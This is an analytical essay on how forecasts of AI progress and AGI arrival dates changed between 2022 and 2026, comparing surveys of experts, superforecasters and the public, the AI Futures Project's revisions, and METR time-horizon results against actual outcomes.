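The date is also conditional. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

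If there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5%. That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This date is approximate because the median probability of 80% and the median dates may come from different experts.

The panel's 2050 date for AGI is later than the 2042 date for HLMI from ESPAI's 2024 survey, but the two events differ too much for this to show that experts had become more cautious. The panel's AGI has to outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as a person. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. AGI should therefore be easier to achieve. Its date may be later partly because AGI has to be on sale and recognised by most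 of the panel, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

### Whether the public responds less or hears less

The public's expected level rose by about a third as much as the experts'. This could mean that members of the public react weakly to AI's progress, or that most of them never hear about it. The average response combines the two:

average response = share who hear the news × response of those who hear it

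The public average would rise by about 0.07 (0.20 × ⅓) if one in three people heard about the year's results and responded exactly as experts did, or if everyone heard and responded a third as strongly. Meikle's respondents gave future dates for things that computers had already done, which suggests that the public average rises less at least partly because people hear less of the news.

Repeated public surveys on when advanced AI will arrive are rare. The closest is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, an organisation that researches attitudes to animals and AI. It asks US adults when AI will be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes three rounds of the survey.

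| Round | Dates | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey | November to December 2021 | 1,232 |
| Main survey | April to May 2023 | 1,169 |
| Supplement | May to July 2023 | 1,099 |

The organisers matched each sample to the US population and excluded anyone who had answered before, so AIMS is a repeated cross-section. Between the main surveys in 2021 and 2023, ChatGPT came out, a Google engineer claimed publicly that a chatbot was sentient, and leading academics and executives signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that respondents in 2023 expected sentient AI sooner than those in 2021 had, with a median estimate of five years.

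The size of that shift is unclear. Anthis and colleagues give five years as the 2023 median in their abstract, but their introduction appears to give the same figure for 2021. Both could be right, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay at five years while the average falls. If it did, the median date would have moved about a year and a half later, from late 2026 to spring 2028, even as the average forecast put sentient AI sooner.

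Other answers suggest that people noticed AI's progress but changed their views only modestly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of how far AI thinks analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the rating for having feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5. The share who thought some AI was already sentient, 19% in 2023, did not change significantly. The largest of these shifts was in the share who thought AI might harm them personally, which rose from 51% to 59%. Few people can have missed ChatGPT, so these small changes are some evidence that the public responds weakly even to progress it has heard about. But a chatbot that writes well isn't necessarily closer to having feelings, and a well-informed person might have changed their answers no more.

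Forecasts seem to depend far more on the exact question than on two years of progress. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers and the US public when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. In both groups, the median date for an even chance of this was 2050. That is more than twenty years later than the date implied by AIMS in 2023 for an event that sounds almost the same. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the median forecast for AGI was two years away. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, the public expects less from AI than experts do. The public can appear to expect faster or slower progress than experts depending on the question, so comparing their forecasts at one point in time helps little in determining which group follows recent performance more closely.

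The Sentience Institute ran another round of AIMS in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). Comparing its forecasts with those from 2023 would cover a period in which AI improved a great deal. AIMS also asks how often people read or watch something about AI. If those who do so often gave earlier dates in 2025 than in 2023 and others did not, that would suggest hearing less about AI explains much of the public's weak response. However, people who choose to follow AI may differ in other ways.

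### Forecasters who publish their reasons

Surveys rarely show why a forecast changed. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its members' forecast dates along with the evidence behind each revision. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

| Update | Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | New median |
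|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion | 2027 | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Lifland, automated coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 |

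Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of the group's forecasters. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar test for all of a company's research staff. The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which reports that Kokotajlo's median moved later while the group was writing the scenario.

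In December 2025 the group also moved its dates later, but mostly for reasons other than new results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it modeled AI as speeding up research less before that point. The forecasters had never fully trusted the old model, so their own views changed less. When the old model gave December 2028, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. By early 2026 he expected an automated coder in early 2032, roughly two years later than before.

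### What moved the dates in April

In April 2026 the group directly credited recent performance, citing METR's revised time horizons and its results for new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

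In a simple extrapolation, the faster doubling time shortens the time needed by 18 months and the lower requirement shortens it by about 6. The longest 80% time horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours. Reaching three years therefore takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the 48 months to about 42.

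Kokotajlo's actual revision was about a year and a half. His model is more complicated, since it includes AI speeding up its own development, but the simple version suggests he was mostly extrapolating a faster rate. The wind experts did the opposite in 2020, when they accepted the new level of costs but hardly changed the expected rate of decline. However, METR's record is only a few years long, so theory would justify giving its latest results more weight than they would deserve for a technology with decades of data.

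Kokotajlo may have counted the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6 contributed to the faster trend and was also the reason for lowering the requirement. Using it for both is justified if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested, but not if he was impressed because it could do long tasks.

A reader made a similar check on another forecaster in an online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Extending the latest trend would bring forward the date when AI can do month-long tasks by only about six months, but the forecaster had moved his date for full automation of AI research forward by two years. He replied that he had also come to expect faster progress and more acceleration from AI itself. A forecast can therefore shift much more than the underlying trend if people believe that progress speeds up further progress, a belief that is hard to check against past data.

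Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered that revenue from Anthropic's coding product had passed $2.5 billion a year, and that some researchers they respect at AI companies kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. The group gave those predictions little weight, but the fact that it used them at all shows that even forecasters who publish their data partly follow each other.

### A new method in August and a surprise in November

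By August the dates had moved about half a year earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the change as small and put more weight on a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers. If U is the current speed-up, A is the speed-up at which an automated coder would exist, and D is the doubling time of U − 1 in months, the wait is:

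months left = D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates of 2 for U, 20 for A and 5 months for D give about 21 months, or May 2028. But U, the current speed-up from AI, is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With U at 1.2, the date becomes May 2029, and with U at 1.04 it becomes spring 2030. Forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore differ by two years because they disagree about how useful AI is today.

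The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Agreement among separate teams would be more reassuring.

Part of the August shift may also come from a change in the question. The forecasters decided that their dates would now assume AI progress as fast as is technically possible, without delays such as a government slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, but others may not have. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without new evidence.

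The largest surprise came less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR estimated Anthropic's AI progress to be about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they name the METR report as the biggest single reason.

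This isn't directly comparable with the August dates for an automated coder, which is a different milestone. But Kokotajlo had already given the harder milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029, so his date moved by about a year or more in under three months.

Whether that was too far depends mainly on how reliable METR's estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 from AI by November had less than a 4% chance. Suppose a forecaster starts from 4% and thinks a report like METR's has a 70% chance of appearing if the speed-up is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should then raise the chance that the speed-up is real to about 23%, which is a big increase but still unlikely.

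The group had reasons to go further. Its members did not fully believe their model to begin with, and such a large surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. Simpler extrapolations of other records, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, also mostly gave dates in late 2027 or mid-2028. One of the group's methods did seem to treat METR's figure as exact, by keeping only the model runs that matched it, and gave February 2027. The date became later when the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about the previous few months.

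Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026. Under the test Nordhaus used, a longer run would suggest that he was absorbing news too slowly. Three revisions are too few to show this, because all three would go in the same direction one time in four by chance. His dates had moved later in 2025, so the pattern over both years looks more like a reversal.

These forecasts are the clearest evidence that some people change their predictions in response to recent performance, because the authors name the results that led them to revise. But people do not always know why they changed their minds, and these authors discuss the evidence with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who don't know each other. They also urge companies to pause or slow AI development, and early dates make that case more urgent. Few researchers who answer ESPAI are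 likely to track METR's results so closely.

### A date that moved later while scores rose

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time, the crowd's forecast date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while benchmark scores rose throughout. The question's conditions could explain the shift, so it may not be evidence against the idea that forecasts follow performance.

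A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to explore all of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within a limited amount of play. If the game or the Turing test remains, better scores on coding or research mathematics do little to bring the date closer. The date could then depend on whether anyone runs the test. If forecasters thought the test had the same chance of being run each year, the date would keep moving later however good AI became, as in the earlier example of the breakthrough.

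The group of forecasters also changes. People who expected an early date may lose interest, and newcomers may read the question's conditions more strictly. Metaculus could separate the effect of this turnover from the influence of the conditions by following only the people who forecast in both August 2025 and July 2026, and asking them which condition they expect an AI to meet last.

### Forecasts from just before and after a result

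An event study compares forecasts made shortly before a piece of news with forecasts made shortly after it, when little else has had time to change. OpenAI's announcement of o3 happened to make such a comparison possible in AI Digest's survey.

A similar coincidence of timing occurred during the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel survey. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the previous record. The institute could compare panelists who answered before that date with those who answered after it.

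For the question about 2040, the comparison could also subtract each person's 2025 answer, which would largely correct for the possibility that late respondents may have been more optimistic all along. It might still miss a real difference. If a tenth of the 264 experts and superforecasters answered in the last three days, it would reliably detect only a difference of about half a level or more, which is more than twice the experts' total change over nine months.

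Bond yields provide new data every trading day, so they allow event studies of many model releases. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, as do people who fear that AI will end in disaster, and lower saving should push long-term yields up. But people who are just less certain about their future income may save more, which pushes yields down. A change in yields after a release could therefore show that investors had responded to it, but not whether they now expected advanced AI sooner. Inflation figures and central bank decisions also move yields, so researchers would need many releases, on days without other important news, before they could attribute the average change to the releases with much confidence.

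## Whether forecasters reacted too little or too much

Several sets of AI forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The comparisons show whether people expected too much progress or too little, and in one case whether they revised their forecasts too much after a particular result. The forecasts cover benchmark scores, revenue and task lengths over one to three years, so they can't show how accurate anyone's date for HLMI is.

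### Task lengths by the end of 2026

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its panel survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year, 8.4 months later. If time horizons double every D months, the answer is:

time horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 × 2^(8.4/D) hours

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implies a D of about 7.1 months. That is close to the average from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member. Recent progress had been faster. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 165 days on its older set of tasks. By April, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months.

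| Pace | Doubling time in months | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | 8.4 | 3.0 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 7.1 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 6.9 | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023, older tasks | 5.4 | 4.4 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023, newer tasks | 4.3 | 5.8 hours |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.0 | 6.4 hours |

METR's trends are for the 50% time horizon, but METR says the 80% trend is very similar. In terms of the learning rule, the median expert gave the recent acceleration a weight K of about zero. A K of 0.27 would have produced a forecast of about 4.1 hours.

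The experts may have had a better reason for their forecast than the table suggests. In August 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, the record at the time. If the record grew from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours by April, it doubled every four and a half months. However, METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55% when it used newer tasks. If the 80% estimate rose by the same proportion, to about 39 minutes, the record doubled only about every seven months. An expert who made that comparison would have been extrapolating from recent performance.

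METR published its result for Claude Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on 8 May, while the survey was still open. If the record had doubled every seven months, it would have reached that level around the end of November. The result already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the experts' median would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in the rest of the year. The published medians don't separate answers given before and after the result. If late respondents saw it and raised their forecasts, the median before 8 May was even lower.

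People betting on the same measure seem to have been less surprised. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, the market *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance on 19 April that the 80% record would reach three hours during 2026. The public's median of three hours implies a chance of only about 50%.

An indirect estimate for later in the year comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Naam's figures imply time horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's, in line with or above the faster trend. But the rule is based on models that METR had already tested, and it may not hold for newer ones.

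### How far to trust the longest measurements

METR has repeatedly warned about its longest time-horizon measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the tests contain too few tasks that long. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress.

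An 80% time horizon of three hours is well below the 16-hour limit, so this problem affects the panel's question less. It still has some effect, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% time horizons from the same fitted curve, and Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Mythos, not three.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who knew this in April could reasonably have expected the 80% time horizon to grow more slowly, since it had recently left the easier range.

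In November, METR added tasks that take people much longer, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. If METR uses the new tasks to score the end of 2026, the panel's forecasts will be compared with results from a different set of tasks than the one that produced the 1.5-hour baseline.

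### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. They finished on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, as Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

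Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
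| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. But they expected too much progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and their green technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction from the solar forecasts, which were too cautious.

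Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend formula. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

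Teams that expected advanced AI to arrive early pointed to impressive recent results. Others objected that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer record. Following that objection would have moved forecasts in the wrong direction on the four AI questions.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

AI Digest's survey collected answers both before and after the announcement of o3, and asked eleven questions about the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI scored the ten questions that have outcomes. The table shows its results for five benchmarks and for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last column gives the gain the median respondent expected as a percentage of the gain that occurred, so a figure below 100% means the respondent underestimated the gain.

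| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
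| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Respondents did much better here than in the 2022 tournament, but they were an unusual group. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and that AI companies were working hard to do well on this one. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right but can't fully explain why scores stopped at about 81%. The respondents' biggest overestimate was of the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

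The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey used an old baseline. Its figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

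FrontierMath is the closest thing to a direct test of over-reaction. The median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The announcement therefore seems to have moved forecasts by about 40 points when 30 would have been right. The overall median of 40% was close to the actual result partly because it combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

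Some of the overshoot may come from the o3 score OpenAI announced. OpenAI reported about 25%, but Epoch AI later measured 18.7% and used its own measurements to score the forecasts. Respondents who trusted the announcement started about six points too high. The later respondents may also have been more optimistic to begin with.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The similar accuracy would make sense if some people expect HLMI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, not because they expect low scores.

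### Todd's comparison in October 2026

Benjamin Todd (2026), who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. He finds that experts also underestimated it, but by less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

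Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, also scored his own five forecasts. Three outcomes were within his ranges or on course to be, and two were far above them. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. Both forecasts were higher than most panelists', but AI reached 40% on FrontierMath and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, and 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Todd also predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, about what the faster trend implied.

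Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had already reached $100 billion by July. They and most other forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which mathematicians have yet to validate. If the solution holds up, the median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected this in about 2050, so forecasts had, if anything, moved in the wrong direction, though a four-year change on a single task may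 be noise. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

However, a comparison made in October 2026 will overstate how often forecasters underestimated progress. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of the year, a score of 40% in October proves the forecast too low, but a score of 20% doesn't prove it too high, because two months remain. Forecasts that were too high can be proved wrong only at the deadline, so an early count leaves them out. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

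### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd says company leaders' predictions were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. But 18 months is three times as long as predicted, and a business that planned around the original date might not consider that a small error. The same ratio would produce a large error in a forecast of several years.

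*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on several measures. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online discussion, pointed out that *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. One of the scenario's growth curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but METR's record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that month that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and Todd put the figure at 70% to 90% in October.

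Revenue is again the exception, because the forecasters underestimated it while overestimating the length of tasks that AI could do. Their scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Naam argues that the usual scorecards miss a much larger overestimate because they compare benchmark forecasts with benchmark results. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real work inside the companies. By Naam's calculation, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than the time horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores. Between June and October, the task length for OpenAI also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

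Some of this gap comes from how each side counts time. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and an expert who knows the work might finish it up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap from 33 or 41 times to three or four. METR also says that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that its time horizons don't show how much of a job AI can automate. The panel's experts may therefore have forecast the benchmark too low, while anyone who treated it as a measure of real work expected too much.

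### What a one-sided error can prove

Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue have mostly been too low, which is consistent with people under-reacting to recent progress. But forecasts that used the evidence well could also have been too low.

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older one. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. If both were equally likely, that was sensible, but the forecasts were bound to look too slow if the faster pace continued and too fast if it didn't.

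The METR staff member made a similar compromise when forecasting the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The staff member forecast 24 hours. If the faster pace was a doubling every four months, this forecast gave it roughly a quarter to a third of the weight. Within about a month, the forecaster considered 24 hours too low. Traders on Manifold also hedged, giving about a 15% chance in December 2025 that the 50% record would reach 16 hours by August 2026 (*Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, 2025). METR introduced its warning about readings above 16 hours on the day it added Mythos, which suggests that the outcome was near or above 16 hours.

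A single surprise may also have made many forecasts wrong at once. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raise scores on every test, so one underlying advance could have decided all four outcomes. In that case, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which experts put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Four wrong forecasts could then be little more evidence of bias than one.

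AI's growing role in its own development could have been such a surprise in 2026. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025. The estimate rests partly on the company's own benchmark index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also cautions that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, in which case forecasters who relied on that period had a misleading baseline.

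This acceleration can't explain all the misses, because some of them came earlier. The LiveCodeBench Pro score was more than double Todd's forecast by December 2025, only two or three months after the acceleration reportedly began. The tournament's forecasts of benchmark scores failed before then, as did those in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues write that in these forecasts, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for several separate misses in the same direction than for one.

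Forecasters who expect progress to slow, but aren't sure, should give ranges wide enough to include the possibility that it continues. In the 2025 survey, respondents who gave 80% ranges mostly did this for benchmarks. Their ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue. The 2022 superforecasters allowed much less for continued progress, giving what happened an average probability of 9.7%. The 2025 benchmark errors are therefore compatible with reasonable uncertainty, while the 2022 superforecasts appear to have been overconfident as well as too low.

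Todd also says he hadn't fully appreciated that when scores grow by a constant proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This mistake has little to do with how much weight to give new evidence. A forecaster who knew the pace exactly could still predict too little progress by adding when they should multiply, much like the people who misjudged Meikle's bank balances. Both this mistake and trend damping would look like under-reaction in a table of errors.

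### Whether larger revisions improved accuracy

In the clearest comparison, forecasters who over-reacted to the o3 announcement still came much closer to the FrontierMath result than those who hadn't seen it. This is better evidence that the news was useful than that large revisions were, since smaller ones would have been even more accurate.

Steinhardt's contests ran long enough to show learning. By the second year, machine learning researchers gave probabilities that matched the outcomes better, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Todd similarly reports that his forecasts improved after he put more weight on the faster trend in late 2025. Kokotajlo's revised doubling time also fits the indirect estimates from later in 2026 better than the panel's seven months. But these forecasters revised towards faster progress while progress was fast. The same habit would have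 made their forecasts worse if progress had slowed, and Kokotajlo's group had expected progress to be faster than it was in 2025.

Superforecasters may have caught up with experts since the 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the 80% time horizon in 2026 was 3.5 hours, slightly above the experts' 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that the two groups on its panel tend to forecast similar progress on most questions. Superforecasters raised their expectations for 2040 by more than experts did. It is unknown whether superforecasters became more accurate as a result, because the 2026 medians are too close to separate the groups and 2040 is far off.

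None of these comparisons tracks how the same people revised their forecasts and then checks those forecasts against a known outcome. The panel's data could make this possible from January 2027, when its questions about the end of 2026 can be scored. The institute could then check whether the people who had raised their 2040 forecasts the most made smaller errors on the 80% time horizon, and whether they overestimated it more often.
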